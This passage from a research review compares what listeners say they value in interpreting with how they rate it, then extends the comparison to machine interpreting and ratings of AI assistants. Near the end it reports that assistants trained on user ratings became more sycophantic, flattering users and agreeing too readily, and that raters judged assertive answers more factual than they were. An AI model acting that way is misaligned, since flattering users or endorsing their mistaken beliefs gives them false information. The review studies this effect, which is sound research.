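Lenglet and Michaux say their result fits the professional norm that words take priority over delivery at specialised conferences. The result also suggests that users may be right to call delivery unimportant. If people learn about as much from a rather flat, hesitant interpreter as from a livelier, more fluent one, their stated priorities reflect their needs better than their ratings do.

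### Whether people know how much they understood

Conference organisers often do without interpreters because they assume that specialists follow English about as well as their own language. Reithofer (2010), in *English as a lingua franca vs. interpreting*, tested this assumption with 58 business students whose first language was German. An Italian professor gave an unscripted talk in English on a new marketing topic. One group heard him in English, and the other heard a professional interpret the talk into German. Reithofer balanced the groups by grades and English proficiency, and had an interpreter sit in a booth and pretend to work.

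The students then answered eleven questions worth a total of 19 points. Those who had heard the professor averaged 8.07, while those who had heard the interpreter averaged 11.98. The difference is about one standard deviation and very unlikely to be due to chance. Reithofer saw the same trend in a pilot with 50 people and in another group of 31.

This wasn't a test of delivery, since the groups heard different languages and the interpreter may have made the talk clearer. But the students who heard English had little reason to expect such a loss. In *Intelligibility in English as a lingua franca*, Reithofer (2020) reports that the 67 people who heard the professor in the three experiments typically rated their own English listening skills 2 or 3 on a scale from 1 (very good) to 7 (very poor).

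These ratings did not reliably predict how much people understood. In one group of 27 business students, those who rated their listening skills higher tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.47), but in the other two groups the correlation was weak. The business students also reported more familiarity with the topic than the interpreting students did, yet their two groups averaged 8.1 and 5.7 points, compared with 8.3 for the interpreting students.

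A question about experience predicted scores better. In all three groups, people who often spoke English with other non-native speakers scored 1 to 2.6 points higher than those who seldom did. People may find it easier to report what they do than to judge how well they do it.

Listeners were better at judging how well they had understood a particular speech than at judging their English in general. Those who heard Reithofer's interpreter scored higher on the test than those who heard the professor, and Albl-Mikasa (2021) reports in *Conference interpreting and English as a lingua franca* that they also thought they had understood more.

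Holub and Rennert's listeners, by contrast, didn't notice that the flat pitch had reduced their understanding. The simplest explanation is that people can sense a large loss but miss a smaller one. A delegate can tell that he was lost for ten minutes, but he may never find out that he missed two figures, because he hears only one version of the speech and can't know what he would have learned from another.

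Rennert's results and Cheung's experiment with falsely low test scores both suggest that ratings depend partly on how much people think they understood. If a dull voice reduces real understanding but not the feeling of having understood, listeners who mark it down must be doing so for some other reason, even if the lower rating happens to be deserved.

### Why the tests disagree

Holub found that monotony can harm comprehension, while Lenglet and Michaux found no significant effect of an interpreter's natural delivery. Small samples may explain much of the disagreement. The table shows how large a real difference had to be for each experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming groups of about equal size. The last column converts that difference into points on Reithofer's test, where scores had a standard deviation of about 3.7.

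| Experiment | Listeners | Detectable difference (standard deviations) | Equivalent on Reithofer's 19-point test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collados Aís | 57 in three groups | 0.9 | 3.4 points |
| Holub | 49 in two groups | 0.8 | 3.0 points |
| Reithofer | 58 in two groups | 0.7 | 2.7 points |
| Lenglet and Michaux | 87 in two groups | 0.6 | 2.2 points |

Listening to a whole talk in a foreign language lowered the scores of Reithofer's students by 3.9 points. A flat voice in their own language would presumably lower scores much less. If it lowered them by one point, a researcher would need about 430 listeners to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even if Lenglet and Michaux's two groups had scored the same, the true difference could easily have been 1.6 points in either direction.

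So the results may not conflict. An experiment of this size would usually miss a small but real loss. When it did detect one, it would probably overestimate the loss, because only an unusually large difference stands out in a small sample.

The recordings also differed in how bad the delivery was. Holub's editing removed variation in pitch that even a tired interpreter would probably keep, whereas the interpreter in Lenglet and Michaux's study was no more monotonous than in the booth. Both findings could be right if delivery has to be very flat before people lose much information. García Becerra's idea of a minimum standard for delivery would predict something similar for ratings.

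Prior knowledge could also hide an effect of delivery. Listeners who know the subject can fill in what they miss, and may answer some questions without listening. Reithofer reduced this problem by using a topic that specialists found highly innovative. Lenglet and Michaux compared 47 listeners who had relevant knowledge with 40 who had less, but each group was split into halves of only about 20. They therefore had little chance of finding out whether delivery mattered more to people who knew less, unless it made a very large difference to one group.

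A test can also miss a loss of comprehension if its questions are too easy or too hard. If everyone gets 18 out of 19, better delivery can hardly raise the scores. Reithofer checked for this and found that between 20% and 80% of the answers to each question were correct. Her questions also reused the wording of the talk, so people only had to recognise the information, not recall it. That is reasonable for a comprehension test, but a delegate has to remember the speech next week without such prompts. If a monotone mainly makes a speech harder to remember, a recognition test straight afterwards will understate the harm.

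The length of the speech doesn't explain the disagreement, since Lenglet and Michaux's lecture was twice as long as Collados Aís's speech and still showed no significant loss. But 20 minutes is short compared with a day of meetings. Collados Aís's lecturers in Jaén complained that a monotone bored and tired them, and both problems would probably get worse over a full day.

### How much of the lower rating is justified

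For halting speech, Garzone's pilot allows a rough answer. Weighted by stated importance, the halting tape scored about 3.2 points lower than the smooth one, and that fall has three sources:

| Source of the fall | Share | Is it justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower scores for voice and fluency | 40% | Yes, by the participants' own priorities |
| Lower score for coherence | 30% | Only if the tape was really harder to follow |
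| Lower score for fidelity | 30% | No, because the translation was at least as accurate |

Between 40% and 70% of the fall could therefore be justified. The lower figure fits Holub and Rennert's results better, since added hesitations alone didn't reduce comprehension. But Garzone's halting tape also had erratic intonation, which may have made the argument harder to follow. Garzone's sample was small, so these percentages are only a guide to how such a fall might break down.

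More of the drop in ratings could be justified when the voice is flat. The 18 people in Collados Aís's test marked the monotonous version down overall but hardly at all for accuracy. They disliked the voice, understood less or both, and any of these is a fair reason for a lower overall rating. In her 1998 experiment, however, the monotone also lowered the accuracy scores. That drop was unjustified even if people had understood less, because a speech that is hard to follow can still be accurate.

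Even a listener with a perfect score on a comprehension test may fairly complain that poor delivery made the speech harder to follow. The lecturers in Jaén agreed more strongly that a monotone made them work harder than that it made a speech difficult to understand. A comprehension test doesn't measure that effort, so a delegate who strains to follow every sentence can get the same score as one who follows with ease. To measure effort, a researcher could give listeners a second task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on, and see whether they react more slowly when the interpreter is dull.

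## How professional and audience judgements differ

Users often can't check accuracy, but interpreters may be able to, because they know what goes wrong when interpreting and often understand both languages. Their judgements can replace users' ratings only if they want the same things from an interpretation as users do and are less swayed by a dull voice.

### What interpreters say matters

For her 1986 survey, Bühler asked 47 AIIC members, including six on its admissions committee, how much each criterion mattered when they sponsored a candidate for membership. In 2008 Pöchhacker and Zwischenberger emailed their questionnaire to about 2,500 AIIC members and got 704 replies, from conference interpreters with an average of 24 years' experience. Chiaro and Nocella surveyed 286 interpreters, who ranked the criteria instead of rating them, and De Gregoris gives the resulting order.

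| Criterion | Bühler: gave it the top mark | Pöchhacker and Zwischenberger: gave it the top mark | Chiaro and Nocella: rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 88% | 1 |
| Logical cohesion | 83% | 75% | 3 |
| Fluency | 49% | 71% | 4 |
| Terminology | 49% | 61% | 5 |
| Grammar | 48% | 54% | 6 |
| Completeness | 47% | 48% | 2 |
| Appropriate style | 17% | 36% | 7 |
| Lively intonation | – | 28% | – |
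| Pleasant voice | 28% | 28% | 8 |
| Keeping up with the speaker | – | 15% | – |
| Native accent | 23% | 14% | 9 |

Interpreters, like users, put accuracy first and voice and accent near the bottom. In the 2008 survey, they also put lively intonation near the bottom, so even professionals say that a monotone matters fairly little.

The importance interpreters gave fluency rose by 22 points between Bühler's AIIC survey and the 2008 one. Chance would not easily produce a rise that large, even with Bühler's small sample. Interpreters may have changed their minds, or the difference in the questions may explain the rise. Bühler's respondents may have been thinking about whether a candidate they sponsored was competent, while respondents in 2008 were asked what mattered in assessing a performance.

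The survey results differ most on completeness. Interpreters placed it second when they had to rank the criteria, but in 2008 nearly as many respondents called it "important" as "very important". An interpreter may see completeness as closely related to accuracy and still think that leaving something out is sometimes right.

Of the 704 interpreters, 43% said that the importance of the criteria varied with the type of meeting. According to their comments, this applied mainly to style and delivery, while accuracy and cohesion mattered everywhere. Some added that they couldn't take full responsibility for cohesion, because an interpreter can only partly repair an incoherent speech. Ng's listeners, by contrast, blamed the interpreter whenever the message was obscure.

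Bühler's list also included qualities of the interpreter as a person or colleague. In her results, as charted by Pöchhacker, 81% of the interpreters called reliability highly important, 73% said the same of thorough preparation, and only 18% of positive feedback from delegates. Most of these interpreters evidently didn't treat the audience's praise as strong evidence of quality when they decided whom to recommend for their association.

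### A corrected comparison with users

Kurz compared Bühler's interpreters with her own 124 delegates and found that the interpreters rated every criterion higher on average. But her "delegates" column matches the average of four groups, one of which is the interpreters. For accent, the interpreters averaged 2.9, the doctors 2.3, the engineers 2.2 and the Council of Europe delegates 2.08. The average of all four is 2.37, almost exactly the 2.365 she gives for delegates alone. She had therefore mistakenly included the interpreters on both sides of the comparison, which made the two groups look more alike than they were.

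Another problem is that the averages count blank answers as zero. Bühler's percentages show that 46 of her 47 interpreters rated voice, and their ratings add up to 145 points, an average of 3.15. Kurz prints 3.085, which is 145 divided by 47. One blank changes the average little, but 11 of the 124 delegates left fluency blank, and counting those as zeros lowers the delegates' average for fluency by 0.3.

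The table corrects both mistakes. The last three columns are new calculations, not figures Kurz published. They are based on the group averages, weighted by group size, and on the number of people who answered each question.

| Criterion | "Delegates" as published | Three user groups only | Three user groups, without blanks | Interpreters, without blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
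| Logical cohesion | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Terminology | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Fluency | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Completeness | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Pleasant voice | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Grammar | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Native accent | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

Interpreters and users rank the criteria in nearly the same order. But interpreters are more demanding mainly on the three criteria that users care about least. The gap is about one point for grammar and 0.6 or 0.7 for voice and accent. The two groups hardly differ on fluency and terminology.

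The grammar gap doesn't depend on how the averages are calculated. Only one of the 46 interpreters who rated grammar put it in the lower half of the scale, compared with 69 of the 121 users. Among the engineers, 22 of 28 did so.

Interpreters have reason to care about grammar, because language is their trade and a sponsor who hears a candidate make basic mistakes will wonder what else she gets wrong. Delegates at an international conference, by contrast, may spend the whole day listening to people make mistakes in a second language. Still, Kopczynski's listeners named bad grammar among the things that irritated them most, so users may mind it more than their importance scores suggest.

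The Council of Europe delegates rated terminology as more important than the interpreters did (3.7 against 3.5), so Kurz's suggestion that interpreters who met their own standards would have exceeded expectations doesn't hold for this group. An interpreter who followed her profession's priorities would have worked harder on grammar than these delegates needed, and perhaps not quite hard enough on terminology.

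### Does expertise reduce the effect of a flat voice?

Collados Aís predicted that monotonous intonation would lower ratings of other qualities more among people who knew less about interpreting. Her 2016 article compares three groups. The first is the 18 people mentioned earlier who rated two pairs of recordings, one lively and one flat in each pair. They were mostly language lecturers and interpreting students, with a few specialists in speech, linguistics and interpreting. The second is five political science lecturers, all regular listeners to interpreters, who rated the same four recordings. She describes both groups as having low or medium knowledge of how interpreting works. The third is the six specialists who rated 30 interpretations from the European Parliament.

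She concludes that the results support her prediction. Listeners in the first two groups scored the interpretation as a whole higher than its intonation when the voice was flat, and lower than its intonation when the voice was lively. The specialists didn't show this reversal, and always gave intonation the lowest score.

This pattern is poor evidence for the prediction. If a researcher changes only the intonation, the score for intonation should move furthest, and every other score should move less. The intonation score will then tend to be below the rest for the flat version and may be above them for the lively one, whoever the listeners are. To find out how much the voice influenced people, it makes more sense to ask how far the overall score fell for each point that intonation lost:

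| Who rated what | Intonation, lively and flat | Overall, lively and flat | Overall fall as a share of intonation fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 listeners, same words in two voices | 4.21 and 2.26 | 4.05 and 2.84 | 62% |
| 18 listeners, two Parliament recordings | 4.00 and 2.92 | 3.92 and 3.26 | 61% |
| Six specialists, five liveliest and five flattest of 30 | 3.28 and 1.97 | 3.43 and 2.28 | 88% |

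On this measure, the specialists' overall ratings followed intonation more closely than the other listeners' did. But we can't conclude that a flat voice swayed them more, because the recordings they heard were real interpretations that differed in many other ways. The specialists also gave the five flattest recordings 2.83 for accuracy and the five liveliest 3.97. The interpreters who sounded flat may have been struggling and made more mistakes, or the specialists may have assumed that a dull voice meant a less accurate interpretation. We can't separate these explanations without an independent count of the errors.

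All six specialists taught interpreting and belonged to the Granada group that had spent years studying how intonation affects ratings, so they may have listened for it more closely than a working interpreter would. The five political scientists were the participants most like ordinary users. Over all four recordings they averaged 3.25 for overall quality, 3.33 for accuracy and 2.98 for intonation, but five people are too few to compare with any other group.

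The article provides good evidence that the specialists were stricter. They gave their five flattest recordings an average of 1.97 for intonation, so they can't have given the flattest one more than that. The 18 other listeners gave that recording 2.92. But training doesn't always make people harsher. In one of the Granada studies, trainee interpreters gave higher overall marks than lay students.

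Pöchhacker and Zwischenberger's one-minute recording is a better test of professionals, because only the intonation varied. The ratings differed by 0.16 points, or about 1.9 standard errors, which is significant by the usual standard only if the researchers predicted which version would be rated higher, as they did. This small difference doesn't show that expertise makes people less affected by a flat voice, because no lay audience rated the same recording and a minute may have been too short for listeners to get bored.

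If expertise did protect people, the most experienced interpreters should have reacted least. Pöchhacker and Zwischenberger found the opposite:

| AIIC members | Lively | Monotonous | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 to 47 | 3.86 | 3.84 | 0.02 |
| Aged 48 to 57 | 3.74 | 3.53 | 0.21 |
| Aged 58 or over | 3.84 | 3.63 | 0.21 |
| At least 30 years' experience | 3.91 | 3.60 | 0.31 |
| Women | 3.92 | 3.71 | 0.21 |
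| Men | 3.57 | 3.60 | −0.03 |

Members with a degree in interpreting or translation also rated the lively version higher than members without one (3.91 against 3.61), while both groups rated the monotonous version about the same. With this many comparisons, a few differences will appear by chance, and the groups overlap. Still, training may teach people to notice intonation, and nothing here suggests that training or experience makes them ignore it.

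The raters' first language made more than three times as much difference to their ratings as the intonation did. The interpreter was a native German speaker working into English. Members whose first language was English gave her 3.30 on average, and those whose first language was German gave her 3.84. Native English speakers may have heard an accent or small mistakes that the others missed, or they may have higher standards for their own language. A user who asked a professional how good an interpreter is would get a noticeably different answer depending on the professional's first language.

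Lay audiences also differ among themselves. Collados Aís re-examined her earlier comparison of science and humanities listeners, in which the scientists had seemed less sensitive to intonation. Both groups had given intonation their lowest score. They disagreed more about how pleasant the voice was and about the interpreter's attitude than about accuracy, cohesion or overall quality, so their judgements of the interpretation as a whole were fairly similar.

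### Catching errors

Professionals are much better placed than audiences to judge accuracy, provided they have the original. But they still miss errors when they judge by ear, since the professionals in Gile's study marked far fewer errors when they listened than when they read. A professional who listens to ten minutes of a meeting will therefore miss a lot, even if she knows both languages perfectly.

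Examiners may face the same difficulty. De Gregoris lists Soler Caamaño, who studied how an examination board judged interpreting, among the researchers who want to assess an interpretation's overall impression. If examiners work from such an impression, their separate marks for accuracy and delivery are less independent than they look on the form. Counting errors in a transcript avoids this problem, although the professionals in Gile's study also disagreed about what to count.

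Users' one advantage in spotting errors is that they know the subject. A surgeon may notice that an interpreter has named the wrong instrument, while another interpreter may not. But this knowledge helps less than one would expect. The Granada law lecturers had trouble noticing when the interpreter used everyday words instead of legal terms. A listener who understands what the speaker must have meant can mentally correct the term and carry on.

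### Producing interpretations and depending on them

Interpreters seldom have to depend on an interpretation themselves. An interpreter who understands the speaker can't easily tell how a colleague's interpretation would sound to someone who doesn't. She may find a clumsy sentence clear because she already knows what the speaker said. The exception is relay, where an interpreter works from a colleague's interpretation instead of the original speech. Interpreters who often work in relay would be particularly useful to ask, because they know the job and also depend on the output.

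Users know things about their own needs that no transcript contains, such as which parts of a talk an interpreter can safely leave out. Meak asked ten doctors with long experience of international conferences what they wanted from an interpreter. De Gregoris reports that they expected accurate figures but were happy for the interpreter to select from data that the speaker showed in a table. They also wanted the interpreter to translate the commentary on films and to interpret the end of a talk and the final debate well. An assessor who counted omissions would penalise an interpreter for skipping half a table, even though the doctors could read it on the screen. Ten doctors can't represent all audiences, and Meak herself said that her results had no statistical value.

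Interpreters and users may also disagree about what the interpreter should do with a bad speech. Pöchhacker and Zwischenberger asked AIIC members how far they agreed with statements about their role, such as that they would soften words that clashed with cultural conventions, or try to make the interpretation clear even if the speech wasn't. The oldest and most experienced members were the most willing to intervene in these ways. Users seem more cautious. In Andres's survey of 49 potential users of consecutive interpreting, summarised by Kurz, 84% said the interpreter shouldn't correct the speaker or embellish the speech. The listeners Kopczynski asked also opposed corrections, but the speakers were willing to accept them.

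Suppose a minister gives a confused answer and the interpreter makes it coherent. A colleague with the transcript may admire her skill. But for a delegate trying to work out whether the minister understands the subject, the confusion was the most useful part of the answer. He will probably still rate the interpreter highly, because he doesn't know she removed it. A professional can see the change, but the delegate should decide whether it was a good one, since he needs the information.

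This suggests dividing the work of assessment between professionals and users. Bilingual professionals with a transcript and enough time can better judge what an interpreter changed or left out, while users can better judge how hard the interpretation was to listen to and, once somebody has pointed out the changes, which ones matter to them. A comprehension test is a more reliable measure of what users understood than either group's opinion. A researcher could have two interpreters list every discrepancy in a recording, then show the list to delegates and ask them to deduct points for each one. Delegates might deduct nothing for a missing table heading and almost all the points for a wrong dose, whereas a simple error count would treat the two the same.

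## What people say and reward in AI output

Machine interpreting is the closest link between interpreters and AI assistants. The software recognises speech, translates it and usually speaks the translation, so its listeners are in much the same position as a conference delegate hearing a human interpreter through headphones.

### Machine interpreting

Fantinuoli and Prandi (2021), in *Towards the evaluation of simultaneous speech translation from a communicative perspective*, compared a commercial speech translation service with professional interpreters. They used a two-minute extract from each of five English speeches, along with the Italian interpretation that delegates had heard. Six raters with a background in interpreting and translation read transcripts. They first scored how intelligible each version was without seeing the original, and then how much of the original's information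 it conveyed. The interpreters scored higher for intelligibility, with 85% of the available points against the machine's 73%, while the machine scored slightly higher for information, with 75% against 73%.

That two-point lead is too small to mean much with five short extracts, and some of the interpreters' losses were probably deliberate. One interpreter turned "we've not spent enough energy, time, and money" into the Italian for "we really have to do more".

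Two of the errors reveal more than the scores do. The machine misrecognised "ICOs", a way of raising money, and produced the Italian for "iced pious", which any listener would recognise as a mistake. A human interpreter turned "overestimating" into "underestimating", in a sentence that typically scored 5 out of 6 for intelligibility. Fantinuoli and Prandi point out that this error might go unnoticed without the original.

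By 2025 the machines still made plenty of audible mistakes. In June of that year, Korybski, Figiel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair*, ran two commercial systems alongside human interpreters at a staged event in Warsaw. They then counted the errors in three samples with 2,073 words of original speech:

| Interpreter | Errors | Words of original speech per error |
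|---|---|---|
| Two interpreters accredited by the EU | 11 | 188 |
| Two final-year students | 27 | 77 |
| Machine 1 | 53 | 39 |
| Machine 2 | 51 | 41 |

One machine voice read a punctuation mark aloud as "dot". The other began referring to a woman as a man in the middle of a sentence about her suicide. Listeners can tell from faults like these that something has gone wrong, much as they can when a human interpreter hesitates. These systems change within months, so the counts apply only to those on sale in mid-2025.

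The listeners in Warsaw were eleven interpreting students, whose opinions will appear in a separate paper. In *The evaluation and reception of the translation quality of three translation modalities*, Liang and Lu (2025) had 80 translation students judge human and machine translation of live streams, and neither group represents ordinary users.

Matsushita (2026), in *Understanding AI interpreting in context*, tested 56 journalists who use interpreting for their work. They followed a climate press conference through either a professional interpreter or an AI service, then took a comprehension test modelled on Reithofer's. Those who heard the interpreter averaged 4.5 out of 10, and those who heard the AI averaged 3.7. If the scores were as spread out as Reithofer's and the groups were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The result suggests that the journalists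 learned less from the AI, but it isn't strong evidence.

Engineers have noticed that good scores on automatic tests don't make a system pleasant to use. Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Interpreting*, call current systems impressively accurate but want to close a "perceived usability gap". *Bridging the Usability Gap* (2026) goes further and claims that users consistently find live machine interpreting far inferior to professional work. But the examples it cites are the Korybski and Matsushita studies, which mainly measured errors and comprehension.

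The best evidence on users' own judgements comes from *Ouvia* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), which collected more than 1,750 exchanges between an English speaker and a Portuguese speaker. The English speaker made a healthcare or everyday request through one of four translation systems. Tests based on answering questions about the message were substantially better than standard quality scores at predicting how usable people found the translation. This suggests that when people need a translation to get something done, they judge it by whether it conveys the information, as the stated-priority view predicts. But a badly garbled translation would also be unpleasant to listen to, which could affect their ratings too.

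Judgements also depend on who people think is speaking. *Audience feedback on platform-mediated simultaneous interpreting in a livestream chat* analyses 1,405 viewer comments on the interpreting of a 2024 keynote by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Most evaluations praised the interpreting as competent, but many viewers speculated that the interpreter was AI, often before anyone discussed the quality. Cheung's listeners likewise judged the same interpretation differently depending on which photograph they saw.

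Garzone compared people's stated priorities with their ratings, but none of this work does. The best evidence on how the two compare is about written answers from AI assistants.

### A large dataset with both priorities and ratings

In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Participants first rated, on sliders from 0 to 100, how important various qualities of AI answers were to them. They then had up to about six conversations each with AI models. In each conversation, up to four models answered the opening question, and the participant rated every answer from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as 1 to 100. Afterwards, participants rated how well their favourite had performed on the same qualities and explained why they had chosen it.

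The PRISM team found only weak correlations between the priorities users stated in the survey and these later answers. But neither set of answers gives effective weights, which a researcher has to find by checking which properties of the AI's responses raised the ratings.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, did this with 29,347 answers that 1,396 of the participants rated. They measured twelve properties of each text and compared answers to the same question, adjusting for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows, for some of these properties, how many points the rating rose with an increase of one standard deviation.

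| Property of the answer | Change in rating | Closest survey item (average importance) |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | +5.6 | None |
| Closer in meaning to the question | +3.7 | Helpful and relevant (89.6) |
| More lists and headings | +1.9 | None |
| Fewer defects, such as repetition | +1.6 | Well-written and coherent (86.8) |
| More phrases urging caution | +0.1 | Safe (80.5) |
| More refusals or disclaimers | −2.1 | None |

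Length was most strongly associated with the ratings, but the survey hadn't mentioned it. Kurz's questionnaire had a similar gap, since it asked about a pleasant voice but not about intonation. Because the survey never asked participants how much length mattered to them, the result doesn't show that they misstated its importance.

Length is also hard to classify as content or delivery. The PRISM team told the models to stay under about 50 words, and the median answer had 57. In answers that short, another sentence may well add a useful fact, so someone who rates the longer answer higher may be rewarding completeness, though a preference for padding would look the same in the data.

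These properties explain only part of what people liked. The model and the answer's position accounted for 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and adding all twelve properties raised this to 25.6%. Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model. The weights from the opening answers predicted the preferred one in 54.8% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

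The most serious omission is that nobody checked whether the 29,347 answers were true, even though people rated the importance of "factual and informative" answers at 88.7 on average, almost the highest of all. Chen and colleagues used the density of numbers and capitalised words as a stand-in for accuracy, but this measure scores five wrong dates the same as five right ones. PRISM therefore can't show how much accuracy affected people's ratings, or that style affected them more.

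### Do people reward what they say they value?

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people who rated a quality as more important responded more strongly to it. Among the measured properties of the texts, they did so only for relevance. For each standard deviation of extra importance that a participant gave to helpfulness, relevance raised her ratings by 0.5 points on top of the usual 3.7.

Relevance is also something users can judge, since they wrote the question and know what they wanted. The checking view predicts that priorities and ratings will match more closely for qualities users can judge. But relevance was only one of seven qualities, and the match was less certain when the researchers used each person's relative priorities instead of their raw scores.

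Chen and colleagues found a clearer match between priorities and ratings when they used other participants' judgments to measure how well each model performed on each quality. People who put a quality relatively high on their own list gave higher ratings to the models that others thought were good at it. The average effect was about 0.85 points for each standard deviation of extra priority. The effect disappeared when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality.

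This fits the earlier model, in which a listener applies her stated weights to the accuracy she perceives. The PRISM participants seem to have rewarded the models that struck people as factual, whether or not they were right. However, the evidence comes from averages over only 21 models, and models that did well on one quality generally did well on the others too, so the qualities are hard to tell apart.

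Surface features affect how factual an answer seems. Participants thought longer answers were more factual and informative, and answers with lists and headings more helpful. These effects were small, and longer answers may actually be more informative, so they aren't clear evidence of spillover. Tone is a better test. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Hosking and others in which raters judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. This is close to the reverse of Garzone's result, where hesitation made an accurate interpretation seem less faithful.

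In PRISM, knowing a person's stated priorities didn't help predict which answer they would prefer. A formula based on everyone's ratings correctly predicted which of two answers a person would rate higher 65.8% of the time. Adding each person's priorities, in four different ways, did not detectably improve its predictions. A more flexible formula with no personal information was right 1.1 percentage points more often.

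People's own past ratings hardly helped either, partly because there were so few. Each person rated about 21 opening answers, fewer than the 32 needed for even moderately precise weights in the experiment proposed earlier. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two halves, the weights from one half were almost unrelated to those from the other. People did still differ in what they preferred. If weights for length follow a bell curve, as the researchers' statistical model assumes, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers, all else being equal.

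### More specific statements

The same participants sometimes wrote that they wanted a shorter or longer answer, and these remarks did predict their ratings. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less. The researchers estimate that someone who asked for a shorter answer every time would reward length about six points less than someone who never mentioned it, roughly cancelling the usual reward. Almost nobody did this, so the estimate extrapolates beyond most of the data, and the software that searched for such requests missed most of the indirect ones. Still, requests made in earlier conversations also predicted later ratings, so participants weren't simply explaining a choice they had just made.

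Three smaller studies compare what people say with what they choose. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 each person's instructions and another copy that person's 13 choices, and asked both to predict what the person would choose from 13 new pairs.

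In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people about their reading habits and tastes, then had each person choose one text from each of 100 pairs of short literary texts, most of them by human writers. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people which of two emails they would rather have AI help with, and afterwards had them rank four possible reasons.

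| Study | What people stated | Correct predictions from statements | Correct predictions from choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis and Huang | Instructions for choosing lotteries | 71% | 74% |
| Chung and colleagues | Reading habits and tastes | 61% | 76% |
| Lai and colleagues | Ranking of four reasons | 58% | 61% |

(The 61% for Chung and colleagues also draws on demographic details. Lai and colleagues used one set of weights for the whole group.)

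Choices predicted better in all three studies, but the size of the gap varied a lot. In the lottery study, it was less than half a decision in 13, and written instructions worked better than choices for about a quarter of participants. The lottery participants had just made similar decisions and could look back at them while they wrote. The readers, by contrast, described their taste in books and then judged 150-word excerpts, which are too short to contain much of the gripping plot a reader might love.

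In the study by Lai and colleagues, people ranked urgency as their most important reason for wanting help with an email, but it had no detectable effect on their choices. The effort of writing the email mattered most. Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, but people ranked effort almost level with urgency (2.18 and 2.06 on average), so their mistake was to give urgency any weight. The study is also about when people want help, which may have little to do with how they rate the help they get.

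People's difficulty in describing their own preferences must partly explain the gaps in the lottery and reading studies, as it did for the people in Farber's thesis who chose between foods. Inability to check can't explain these gaps, because the lottery players saw every prize and probability and the readers had the whole excerpt. When Ellis and Huang had an AI model write the instructions instead, predictions from those instructions were about as good as predictions from choices, so the information can be put into words. The participants were also poor at judging whether their instructions or their choices would represent them better.

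### What happens when ratings train the assistant

When an AI developer trains on ratings, the habit that leads a listener to overrate a lively interpreter changes the product, not just one evaluation. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRISM-X* by inviting back 530 of the PRISM participants in September 2025.

Two years after writing a description of how AI should behave, 92% of participants agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although the share who used AI daily had risen from 5% to 32%.

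Each person compared four assistants without knowing which was which. One was a generic version of Meta's Llama model. The researchers had trained a second on the ratings of all PRISM participants, and a third on those ratings with an adjustment for the individual. The fourth received a written prompt about the person, containing either demographic details alone or a summary that also covered her stated preferences and earlier conversations. People chose their favourite from the opening answers as follows:

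| Assistant | Share of first choices | Average length of opening answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, with individual adjustment | 31.8% | 355 characters |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | 355 characters |
| Generic | 22.0% | 306 characters |
| Given a written prompt about the person | 17.7% | 262 characters |

(The length for the two trained assistants is their joint average.)

The written prompts made the assistant less popular than one with no information about the user. Most of the drop came from prompts with only demographic details. Conversations with those assistants averaged 52 out of 100, while conversations using the fuller summaries averaged 59, about the same as the generic assistant. Length explains much of the remaining difference, because the assistants with prompts wrote the shortest answers. Each additional 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being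 the favourite by 1.57. If four answers were otherwise equally attractive, making one 100 characters longer would raise its chance of being the favourite from 25% to about 34%.

The PRISM team limited the length of answers partly to keep it from influencing people's preferences. The ratings still favoured longer answers, though none of the sliders covered length, and an assistant trained on those ratings learned to write more.

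Training also made the assistants more sycophantic, meaning that they agreed too readily, flattered without cause or avoided disagreement. They behaved more like a friend, too, and gave more specific answers. An AI model scored each trait from 1 to 10. The last column below multiplies the increase in each trait by its estimated effect on people's ratings, with length held constant:

| Trait | Increase after training | Rating points per step | Approximate gain |
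|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the user's request | 0.46 | 4.9 | 2.2 points |
| Sycophantic | 0.50 | 2.3 | 1.1 points |
| Seeking a relationship | 0.63 | 1.1 | 0.7 points |

The two trained assistants scored 4 to 6 points higher than the generic one. On this rough calculation, specificity accounts for about twice as much of that gain as sycophancy does. Specificity here means dealing with the person's particular problem, which is a sensible thing to reward.

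These figures don't prove that flattery caused the higher ratings. Someone in a good mood may get warmer replies from an assistant and also rate it more generously. To settle this, a researcher would have to show people the same advice with and without the flattery. Kirk and colleagues also measured reactions within a single session, so they couldn't see whether people later tired of the flattery or made a bad decision because of it.

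An interpreter with a lively voice can still be accurate, but a sycophantic assistant that agrees with a user's mistaken belief gives her false information. If she doesn't know the belief is false, she has no reason to rate the answer lower.

Ratings also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the assistant. After each set of four conversations, the PRISM-X participants scored the assistants and ranked them. The highest-scoring assistant was ranked first only 69% of the time. If people are this inconsistent about conversations they have just finished, we can't expect a survey from two years earlier to predict their favourites very well.

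### Expert and lay readers

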